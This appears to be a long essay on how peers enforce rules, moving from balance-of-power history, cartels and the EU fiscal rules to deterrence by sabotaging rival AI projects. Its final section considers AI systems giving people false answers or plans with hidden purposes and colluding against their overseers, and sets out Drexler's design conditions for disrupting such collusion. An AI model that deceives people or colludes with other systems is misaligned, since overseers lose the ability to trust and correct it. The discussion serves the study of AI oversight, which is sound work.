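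Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that almost all the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe. Theorists had developed the theory to explain European history, so that history could not show that it held elsewhere. With six other scholars, they produced eight studies of other systems. Two cover Rome, and the others cover the Middle East during Assyria's rise (900–600 BCE), the Greek city-states facing Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

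They defined balancing strictly, counting an alliance only if its purpose was to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joined the strongest power to defeat a local rival counted as helping that power, however sensible this seemed at the time. They also asked whether states had at least tried to balance in systems where one of them came to dominate, which would still have counted in the theory's favor.

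One state usually came to dominate the others. "The brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance," Kaufman and his co-editors write. Assyria, Rome, Qin in China and the Maurya empire in India each came to control most of the system around it. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), the group's joint article, concludes that more than 2,000 years of evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

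Coalitions were weak or late for several reasons. Safety from a dominant state is a public good, so each government would rather leave the fighting to others. Governments often could not tell which of several ambitious neighbours would become the main danger, and weakening one might help another to dominate. A state might also sensibly side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour, and learn too late that the distant power was the greater threat.

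Coalitions were often not the main reason that attempts at domination failed. According to the joint article, a rising state could dominate only if it could govern what it conquered and the system's boundaries stayed fixed. Many conquerors could not administer their new provinces, and others met new powers from outside the system. The historian Ludwig Dehio attributed Europe's long balance to such outside powers, since Russia and later the United States entered when a state at the centre grew too strong.

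The choice of cases and dates probably makes the record look somewhat worse for Waltz than it was. The study of India ends with the emperor Ashoka's death in 232 BCE, but his empire broke up within about fifty years. Assyria itself fell to an alliance of Babylonians and Medes, who destroyed its capital in 612 BCE. Coalitions can form eventually, but this one came too late for the kingdoms Assyria had already conquered. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a summary of a review of four books on the subject, similarly concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory but that a weak one might hold.

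The weak version is of limited use to peers who want to rely on one another. They can hope that others will notice a threat and prefer to stop it, but they have no assurance that others will act in time.

### Letting someone else fight

Political scientists call it buck-passing when a state leaves others to stop a state that is trying to dominate. It is a form of second-order free-riding, and it can be a reasonable gamble. Suppose that A, with a strength of 40, attacks B, with 35, while C, with 25, stays out. If A and B each lose 15 in the fighting, they end with 25 and 20, and C, still at 25, is tied with A as the strongest. But if B falls quickly and A absorbs half of its strength, A has 57.5 and no one can save C.

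Distance affects who takes this gamble. Neighbours of a rising state are its most likely victims, and they can defend their own ground with fairly few resources. States further away would have to send forces a long way to meet a smaller danger, so they are more tempted to leave the matter to the neighbours. Very weak states may submit, because their help would hardly change the result. Some states join the aggressor for a share of the spoils, which political scientists call bandwagoning for profit. This does more damage than neutrality, because B faces 65 instead of 40 if C joins A rather than standing aside.

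### Qin and its six rivals

Seven large states fought over China in the fourth and third centuries BCE. Qin, in the west, grew stronger after its minister Shang Yang reorganised its farming, taxes and army from the 350s. Its rivals knew they could defeat it together, because in 296 BCE an alliance of Qi, Han and Wei had broken through the pass that guarded Qin's heartland and forced it to return land.

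But the allies also wanted one another's land. In 284 BCE Qin joined several of its rivals in an attack that crippled Qi, the state best placed to oppose Qin. From about 266 BCE Qin befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones, and it bribed ministers abroad to keep their rulers out of alliances. It conquered all six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the furthest away, stayed out of the fighting until it was the only one left, and then surrendered.

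Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), sees a general pattern in such episodes. As Kaufman and colleagues summarise her work, whatever makes it hard for states to unite also helps an expanding state, which can reward individual states for staying out of a coalition. Everyone could see whose armies were marching, so detection and attribution were never the difficulty. For much of the period the six states together were strong enough to stop Qin, but they were unwilling to bear the burden and unable to act together. Repeated defeats eventually left them too weak as well.

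### The coalitions against Napoleon

Napoleon also beat many of his enemies one at a time. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while he defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. It fought him the next year, after Austria had left the war, and lost. Austria fought him in 1809, when Russia was nominally his ally. In 1812 Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia.

Napoleon lost most of an army of about half a million when he invaded Russia in 1812, and the next year Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden and Britain fought him together. They agreed to attack his marshals and avoid battle with Napoleon himself until they could combine their armies. In March 1814, in a treaty signed at Chaumont, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised not to make a separate peace. Each would keep 150,000 men in the field, and Britain would pay the other three a total of £5 million.

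These terms addressed what had gone wrong before. Britain's money lowered the cost of punishing France for the states that did most of the fighting, and the promise stopped Napoleon from buying off one enemy while he dealt with another. No higher authority could enforce the promise. The four powers probably kept it because they had all learned what happened to a state that faced Napoleon alone, and because he was already losing. The fact that he was already losing limits how much credit the treaty deserves. Europe's combined strength had exceeded France's for years, but the coalition that actually formed was stronger than France only after Napoleon had ruined his own army.

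### The Concert of Europe

After Napoleon's defeat, the victors agreed to meet and settle disputes together, and in 1818 they admitted France. This arrangement became known as the Concert of Europe. No two of its great powers fought each other until the Crimean War, almost forty years after Waterloo.

Belgium shows how the members restrained one another. When the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, France might have been able to take the country. French troops entered in 1831 to drive out a Dutch army, but they left under pressure from the other powers, and a treaty of 1839 made Belgium independent and neutral. Meetings let governments state what they would not accept before anybody had gone too far to retreat, much as a charter does for a ruler's subjects in Weingast's model. As a member, France also had something to lose, and it could give way to a conference more easily than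 to a rival's threat.

Exhaustion after two decades of war may explain as much of this peace as the meetings do. The Concert also protected its members better than it protected other people. Austrian troops crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821 with the approval of Russia and Prussia, and French troops did the same in Spain two years later. Britain objected both times but did not stop them. Because the great powers showed restraint towards one another, no rival of Austria or France would come to the aid of the Neapolitan and Spanish liberals.

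### The League of Nations and Ethiopia

The League of Nations replaced shifting alliances with collective security, a promise by every member to act against any aggressor. Its Covenant treated an unlawful war against one member as an act of war against all, and required them to cut off trade with the offender. Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member, on 3 October 1935. The League's Council named Italy the aggressor four days later, and about fifty governments agreed to impose sanctions.

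Few cases of peer enforcement have had faster detection, clearer attribution or more willing signatories. From November 1935, League members stopped lending to Italy, selling it arms and buying its goods. But they left out oil, which the Italian army needed most, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly proposed giving Italy a large part of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, and the British minister resigned. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

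Britain and France had the strength to stop Italy, but they hoped for its help against Germany. Punishing Italy risked losing that help, and the Covenant had not removed that risk. They could also point out that the United States was outside the coalition and its companies could have gone on selling oil to Italy. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. If so, the sanctions failed more from lack of will than from lack of power. They angered Italy without stopping it, and Ethiopia, which the rule was meant to protect, had no vote on what the enforcers exempted.

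### Why a growing state cannot promise restraint

Qin, Napoleon and Mussolini had all attacked somebody before coalitions moved against them. A state that is only growing stronger can frighten its neighbours without breaking any rule, and may be unable to reassure them even if it sincerely wants to. Robert Powell, a political scientist, analysed this difficulty in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

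Suppose that two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. A war would settle who owns it from then on and would cost each side 10. The declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but next year, once its rival has grown, with probability only 0.2. Fighting next year would bring it an expected 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so its rival will have no reason to give it more than 10 then. Even if the rival hands over the full 100 this year, the declining state gets only 110 from peace, which is less than the 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 it expects from fighting now.

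The rising state expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from an early war, so both states would do better with a peaceful split that gave it 60 and the other state 140. But that split requires the rising state to hand over 40 next year, when nobody will be able to make it give up more than 10. They fight, although both know that war is wasteful, because the rising state cannot bind itself now, while it is weaker, to keep the agreement once it is stronger.

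A slower shift removes the danger. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, its threat of war would still be worth 40 next year. Peace could then bring it as much as 140, more than the 130 from fighting. In this example, it strikes early only if it expects its chance to fall below 0.4. Similarly, Powell's general result is that war becomes likely when power shifts quickly and by a large amount relative to the losses fighting would cause.

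Preventive war is a poor form of peer enforcement because it punishes growth instead of defection, and so raises r, the chance that the others sanction a rule-keeper. Repeated interaction does not help much either, because the threat of future punishment does little to deter an agent that expects to soon be too powerful to punish.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In the early 1960s, the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites both examples and expects AI to create the same temptation to attack preventively.

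Their main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. If one system could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, a developer could run 10,000 copies of it. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A state that did this first might build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and use it to produce weapons that no rival could resist. Or it might lose control of the system. Either would endanger rivals, so they would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

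Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe a series of increasingly severe steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly degrade the training of an AI system, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, bomb them and, finally, threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think this deterrence already exists by default, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

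They also propose ways to make the stand-off safer. States would explain in advance what they would do at each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. AI systems might one day inspect a site and report whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets. The stand-off would give states time to work out better forms of verification.

Sabotage deters mainly by removing the gain a violator expects, whereas the fines and boycotts in earlier sections add a loss. Strategists call the first deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. When the prize is enormous, denial needs a very high success rate. If dominance would be worth 100 to a state and its project costs 1, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile.

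### Whether rivals could see the danger and stop it

Critics doubt that sabotage could be so reliable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development by international agreement, argues that sabotage would usually only cause delay. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts the current one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the paper describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

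Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't guarantee that a rival's project fails. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Its refusal to negotiate or allow inspections would also reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but slowing a state that believes its survival is at stake achieves less than deterring it.

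Detection may be harder still. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, notes that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors. A government that misses such an advance may respond too late, and one that mistakes a large chip purchase for a bid for dominance may attack a project that threatened nobody. Arnold adds that each side has a reason to strike first because it knows the other may strike on weak evidence.

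Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race towards superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposal, and that inspections would at least improve that information. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like those inspections to know when its threat applies. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but this would amount to blackmail and greatly raise the risk of war.

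### Where to draw the line, and what happens after an attack

Italy's army crossed a border on a particular day, but AI research may never cross such a clear line. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A developer could let its AI systems do slightly more of the research each month, and no single month's increase would seem to justify an attack. MIRI has a related objection to using the intelligence recursion as a limit, which is that very little time may remain to react once AI systems can do all the research. It would prefer limits on advanced chip factories or on the concentration of computing power, which outsiders could check earlier, though these would mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI.

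Hendrycks and Khoja regard a large group of AI systems doing fully automated research as a clear enough limit, and they expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact limit. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. States could talk continually about what worries them and use mild sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

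The cyberattack example helps answer the charge of vagueness, but it also supports the critics' concern about escalation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy review of 2018, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear reply. A Chinese government planning to disable an American data centre would have to take that possibility seriously, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The threat of retaliation could then deter enforcement, as it did in Nikiforakis's experiments when players could take revenge on those who punished them.

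In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also fears that governments watching each other closely would soon start seeing threats that were not there. In an earlier critique, he and two colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that the two countries improve their intelligence, keep up with each other, make their societies and data centres harder to damage, and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

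Hendrycks and his co-authors, who propose sabotage, want data centres to stay vulnerable so that no state can escape its rivals' reach, while Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them. Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive in many small and uneven steps. In the numerical example, that resembles a fall from 0.7 to 0.5, which both states can live through peacefully. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about a recursion, the fall could be much steeper, and hardened data centres would then help the leading state become too powerful for any coalition to stop.

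Promises do little to settle a case like that. In his review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney notes that almost nothing the United States could say before achieving dominance would bind it afterwards. It might build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but it may not want to limit itself in this way. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%, the chance that it would then carry out serious sabotage at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that a sequence of steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

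The best outcome Delaney describes is a negotiated slowdown between the United States and China, which would then share the future between them. Other countries would gain if this prevented a war or a system that nobody could control. But countries that can neither build nor sabotage superintelligence are not essential in Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's sense, and they would have little say in how the two powers used the systems they eventually allowed each other to build.

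## Enforcers who spare or serve one another: cartels and the European fiscal rules

Peers can be strong enough to punish one another and still fail the people a rule should protect. They may overlook each other's violations, as European finance ministers did with two large budget deficits in 2003. They may also enforce a rule that serves only themselves, as cartel members do at their customers' expense.

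### How France and Germany escaped a formal notice

Countries that share the euro have promised to keep their yearly budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. A government that borrows heavily could push up interest rates for the others or need them to rescue it. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pressed for, set out a procedure for dealing with offenders. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors budgets and recommends each step, but the member countries' finance ministers decide whether to take it. In *Why Did the Stability and Growth Pact Fail?*, de Haan, Berger and Jansen argue that the pact's most severe weakness is that the ministers who draft national budgets also judge whether those budgets break the rules.

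In 2003 France had a deficit of 4.1% of GDP and Germany one of 3.9%. On 25 November the Commission asked the ministers to give both countries formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before sanctions. Larger countries had more votes, and a proposal needed two thirds of them. The accused country could not vote on its own case, but it could vote on the other's. The Council of the EU's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), a press release on the meeting, lists who supported each proposal on France. With the voting weights of the time, the result was:

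| Proposal on France | In favour | Votes, out of 60 (40 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Give formal notice | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Greece, Netherlands, Spain | 30 |
| Suspend the procedure | Belgium, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal | 40 |

The votes on Germany were the same, except that France voted in Germany's place. Each country therefore supplied 10 of the 40 votes that suspended the other's case, and 40 was the minimum needed.

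But the two countries could not have blocked the notices by themselves. Even if neither had been able to vote on the other, the Commission would have had only 30 votes out of 50, short of the two thirds it needed. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, blame the "mutual backing of the accused and prospective deficit delinquents". The prospective ones mattered as much as the accused, since Italy's 10 votes would have been enough to pass both notices. According to a cable that Scoop published as *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, American diplomats thought Italy had changed sides out of self-interest, because it might be "standing in German shoes next year".

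The ministers had some grounds for leniency. Growth had been much weaker than anyone expected in the spring, and the Commission itself wanted to give both countries an extra year. It had also accepted in May that Germany was taking the measures the ministers had asked for. German officials complained that a notice would punish their country for doing the right thing. In the deterrence condition, such a punishment would have raised r. This defence suits Germany better than France. The cable reports that German officials privately thought France had shown disdain for the pact, and that the Commission nevertheless expected Germany to support France whatever the merits of its case.

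The Commission took the ministers to court. In July 2004 the judges annulled the suspensions because the ministers had replaced the agreed procedure with one of their own. But the judges could not annul the ministers' failure to give notice, because, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), a vote that falls short of a majority produces no decision for a court to review. In December a new Commission dropped both cases, as EUSA Review's *The EMU Stability and Growth Pact* (2005) recounts.

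### Judges who expect to be judged next

The fishers at Alanya also expected to change places, but this made them more willing to help one another against intruders. Finance ministers could expect to need leniency more often than help. An intruder at Alanya took a particular man's catch that day, whereas a French deficit did little obvious harm to any other government. The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned that the decision carried "serious dangers", but the markets hardly reacted. Whether taking turns encourages enforcement seems to depend on whether members expect to be the next victim or the next offender.

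Leniency can also spread. In a model by de Haan and colleagues, ministers are less likely to punish a violator when many others are violating too. Suppose a looser budget is worth 10 to a government, and the chance of a penalty is 0.5 if it is the only offender but 0.1 if most of the others offend as well. A penalty of 15 never deters, because the expected loss is at most 7.5, while a penalty of 120 always does, because the expected loss is at least 12. A penalty of 50 deters only as long as the others obey, so governments facing that penalty may all comply or all overspend, depending on what they expect the others to do.

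The penalty in this model includes lost influence as well as fines. De Haan and his co-authors argue that large countries lose less, because the others have to bargain with them anyway. Between 1997 and 2002 the small member states had an average surplus of 1% of GDP, and the large ones an average deficit of 1.5%. Only a handful of countries count as large, so the comparison is weak evidence. Not every minister voted as self-interest would predict, either. The Netherlands supported both notices, although its own deficit for 2003 turned out to exceed 3%.

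### Fines that pass unless ministers block them

After the euro crisis, governments tried to make it harder for ministers to spare one another. Under the 2011 reform, a sanction proposed by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it, as a European Parliament summary explains. In a separate treaty, euro-area governments also promised to support the Commission at other stages of a deficit case unless a qualified majority opposed it. The Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact*, a text on later proposals for Spain and Portugal, describes both rules.

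This change would have reversed the result in 2003. Thirty of the 60 votes favoured giving notice, so at most 30 could have opposed it, and blocking it would have taken 40. An undecided minister who abstains now helps the Commission instead of the offender.

The rule was tested in July 2016, when ministers agreed that Portugal and Spain had not taken effective action on their deficits, which exposed both to fines of up to 0.2% of GDP. *The second death of the Stability Pact* (Gros, 2016) points out that ministers would have needed a two-thirds majority to stop a fine. But the Commission proposed cancelling the fines, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* reports that the ministers let this stand. Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister and a well-known advocate of strict budgets, had reportedly telephoned commissioners to argue against fining Spain. *The excessive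 deficit procedure has never led to a fine* (auf dem Brinke, 2016) notes that no country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

So the reform made it harder for ministers to protect an offender but left the Commission free to do so. National governments nominate the commissioners, who also need their cooperation on everything else. When Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, was asked earlier that year why it kept giving France more time, he answered, "because it is France". A fine also enlarges the deficit it punishes, which gives even an impartial enforcer a reason to hesitate.

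The roles have since changed again. In November 2026 ten countries were under the procedure, and the Commission put eight of the cases on hold, including those of France and Italy (ACTMedia, *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case*, 2026). It judged that the French and Italian budgets for 2027 complied with the rules and that those of Germany and Finland were at risk of breaking them (The Brussels Times, *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*, 2026). Bonini, in *I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* (2026), remarks that the former champions of austerity are now breaking the rules. Germany avoided a procedure through an exemption (UNN, *ЄС пригрозив Німеччині та Франції санкціями через надмірний дефіцит бюджету*, 2026).

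The Commission can suspend the procedure when a government follows its recommendations, so a case on hold is not necessarily a favour to the offender. The pact may well have led some governments to borrow less. But a country that expects its own budget to be judged within a few years still has good reason not to insist on fines.

### Hungary, Poland and the power of one ally

If punishment requires unanimity, a single ally can protect an offender. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows member states to suspend the voting rights of a government that seriously and persistently violates values such as democracy and the rule of law, but only after every other government agrees that it has done so. The Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017 over laws that brought judges under political control, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary the following September.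 The Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, promised to veto sanctions against Poland, and the Polish government promised to do the same for Hungary.

Unanimity is difficult to reach even without such a pact. If 26 governments were each 95% likely to vote against an offender, independently of one another, they would all do so only 26% of the time, and a single committed ally of the offender would reduce that chance to zero. In 2016 the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested proceeding against both countries together, so that neither could vote to save the other. This would have required a generous reading of the treaty, which excludes only "the Member State concerned" from the vote.

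The veto only partly explains the inaction. Article 7 also allows a milder finding, that there is a clear risk of a serious breach, which needs the support of only four fifths of the governments. Ministers held hearings on Poland for years without even voting on that finding. The Commission closed the case in May 2024, after Polish voters had replaced the government.

EU governments achieved more once they no longer needed unanimity. A 2020 regulation lets a qualified majority of them withhold EU money from a country whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. Hungary and Poland held up the whole budget for several weeks to try to stop the regulation. In December 2022 ministers used it to freeze €6.3 billion meant for Hungary.

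### How a cartel catches a cheat

Firms in a cartel have a stronger motive to punish than finance ministers do, because a member that cheats takes their customers. They also can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement, so they have to enforce it themselves. Stigler put this enforcement problem at the centre of his account of collusion in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). An open price cut gains a firm very little because its rivals will match it at once, so a member that wants to cheat has to offer its discounts in secret.

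A secret discount is harder to hide when more customers receive it. If each customer who gets the discount has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, a firm that offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure. A discount to one very large buyer brings in as much business and will probably stay hidden. Cartels should therefore find it easier to exploit many small customers than a few large ones. Stigler also observed that a government gives a cartel an ideal way to detect cheating when it opens sealed bids in public and announces who offered what.

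Sometimes the firms in a cartel see only that the market price has fallen, and cannot tell whether a member sold more than its share or demand was weak. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this case in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, the firms restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger. They then all produce freely for a fixed time, which amounts to a price war, before restricting output again.

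Suppose each firm earns 10 a month while the cartel holds and 4 a month during a price war, and can make an extra 3 by secretly overproducing for a month. The price falls below the trigger in 10% of months when everyone complies and in 50% when one firm cheats, so cheating adds 0.4 to the chance of a war. This is q − r in the deterrence condition. A one-month war costs a firm at most 6, so the expected loss from cheating is at most 2.4, which is less than the gain of 3, and firms cheat. If wars last two months, each firm averages 9 a month over the long run. It earns 8 during a war instead of the 18 it would average over two months, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than the gain, and nobody cheats.

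Even so, the cartel in this example spends a sixth of its time in price wars, during which customers pay less. Its members know that weak demand caused every war, because nobody had a reason to cheat. They have to fight anyway, since overproducing would become profitable if they began to let low prices go unpunished. Like Kandori's contagious defection, this punishment works without anyone identifying a cheater, and it falls on members who kept the rule.

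Porter found a pattern of this kind in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a railway cartel that openly set freight rates from Chicago to the east coast in the 1880s, before American law banned such agreements. Periods of high rates alternated with price wars.

### How long cartels last and why they end

Stigler's argument led many economists to expect that cheating would soon destroy most cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that many cartels survive. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but they were split between those that collapsed within a year and those that lasted far longer. Cheating ended some of them, but more often the difficulty was that new firms entered the market or that members could not agree on how to adjust their bargain when conditions changed.

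In a later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart. Retaliation may be as much a symptom of trouble as a cause, because members never have to carry out a threat that works. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. For example, a firm that had sold more than its quota might buy goods from one that had sold less, which corrected the imbalance without a price war. Of the cartels in their sample from the 1990s, 79% exchanged sales figures to check for cheating, and a third had agreed on transfers between members.

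These samples contain only discovered cartels. Those that escape detection may be better run and last longer, so the findings could understate how well members can discipline one another.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities use cartel members' knowledge of one another against them through leniency programmes, under which the first member to confess and supply evidence escapes punishment while the others are fined. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel in which other manufacturers had to pay €2.93 billion (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

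Leniency for the first cartel member to confess works largely by making the members afraid of one another. Suppose two firms each expect another 30 in profit from their cartel. If neither confesses, there is a 0.2 chance that an authority will convict them and fine each firm 100, so silence is worth 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10 to each. Now suppose the first to confess pays no fine. A firm that trusts its partner should still keep quiet, because confessing would bring it 0. But if the partner is going to confess, a firm that stays silent loses 100, while one that also rushes to confess has an even chance of escaping the fine and so an expected loss of 50. A firm should therefore confess if it thinks its partner is more than one-sixth likely to do so.

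Evidence on how well leniency works is mixed. In 1993 the United States made immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began. Nathan Miller estimated in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the change made authorities 62% more likely to detect a cartel and reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. Nobody can count the cartels that authorities missed, so his estimates depend on a model of how firms behave. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found no significant impact from the stronger amnesty policy. International cartels became more likely to end after 1995, according to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, but authorities were pursuing them harder in several ways at that time.

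Leniency can even strengthen a cartel's discipline, because members who catch another member cheating can punish it by reporting the cartel to the authorities. In a laboratory experiment that Maria Bigoni and colleagues published in 2012, leniency deterred people from forming cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell only when the experimenters paid a reward for reporting. All these schemes also need an authority that can fine the firms that did not confess, so they would not have worked on the finance ministers of 2003, who themselves decided whether anybody would pay.

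### Why customers need power of their own

Openness among peers can hurt outsiders. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers compare. Within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20%, and the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the figures had probably helped the producers to coordinate. The figures showed producers which of their rivals had given discounts, and so raised q in the deterrence condition for any rule against discounting among them.

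Small numbers, long relationships and quick retaliation help firms keep safety promises to one another, but also help them keep prices up. Regulators therefore often try to make it harder for competitors to enforce anything among themselves. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission stopped container shipping companies from announcing price increases that they had not committed to. They also cite the French mobile telephone market, where three companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012, and all three then launched low-cost brands. Somebody has to decide which agreements among competitors should be made harder to enforce, and the competitors are poorly placed to do it.

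Customers can sometimes protect themselves. A very large buyer can tempt a cartel member to cheat, as Stigler's reasoning implies, or help a new firm enter the market. Small customers usually need a legal right to act. American law lets firms that bought directly from a cartel sue for three times what it overcharged them, so they don't have to wait for one of its members to confess.

The European fiscal rules gave outsiders no comparable right. De Haan and colleagues contrast them with the balanced-budget rules of American states, citing the economist Robert Inman, who found that the strong state rules let anyone affected complain to a court or panel independent of the politicians who set the budget. Under the pact, a saver or taxpayer who feared the effects of another country's deficit could not start a case. The Commission could start one but could not make the ministers vote for a penalty.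 In Poland, by contrast, judges could refer questions about their own independence to the European Court of Justice while other governments were still holding hearings.

A right to complain does little good if the court or regulator sides with the offenders. Medieval guilds bought their monopolies from the rulers who might otherwise have protected customers, and customers had nothing comparable to offer.

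## The case for and against AI systems checking one another

Several writers have proposed that AI systems watch one another, because human inspectors may be unable to check systems far more capable than they are. Such a system could give people a false answer, or a plan with a hidden purpose, without anyone noticing. By contrast, customers who suspect a cartel can turn to a regulator that understands the industry about as well as the firms do.

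### Critics, auditors and the engineer's control over collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants people to get reliable answers from systems they do not trust. If an AI designed a vaccine factory and nobody could tell whether the design was safe, Drexler would have several differently trained systems propose designs and others search those designs for faults. One critic can defeat a deception by exposing it, even if all the others keep quiet.

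The usual objection is that proposers and critics would conspire. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances, and that designers can choose them:

| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A conspiracy can succeed without everyone | One defector ruins it |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Any two systems can communicate freely | Information passes through limited channels |
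| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and limited visibility |
| Every system knows these circumstances | The systems lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation |

Developers already have ordinary reasons to choose most of the options in the right-hand column. They get better answers by comparing different systems, and more consistent ones from a model that doesn't remember earlier questions. Such a model also cannot build a relationship with an accomplice. Developers can withhold a shared clock so that systems cannot time a joint move. They can also restart a system from a saved state to see how it answers many variations of one question. Drexler would often count copies of one model as a single source of information, because they may deceive people in the same way.

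The conditions in the right-hand column are nearly the opposite of those that helped groups keep a rule in earlier sections. Small numbers, repeated dealings, visible conduct and conversation all made cooperation easier, including among price-fixers. Drexler removes these conditions because he fears that AIs would cooperate against people, but removing them also leaves the AIs with little means of punishing one another. The AIs detect violations and people impose the sanctions, much as a competition authority fines a cartel after a member confesses. This combination of peer monitoring and third-party enforcement works only while people can still replace a system that misbehaves.

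### A law that powerful AIs need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether powerful AIs will share their values. He compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has little work to offer and cares mainly that the locals respect property, whatever else they believe. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act very differently. These people need to know what behaviour to expect from one another but don't need to agree about much else.

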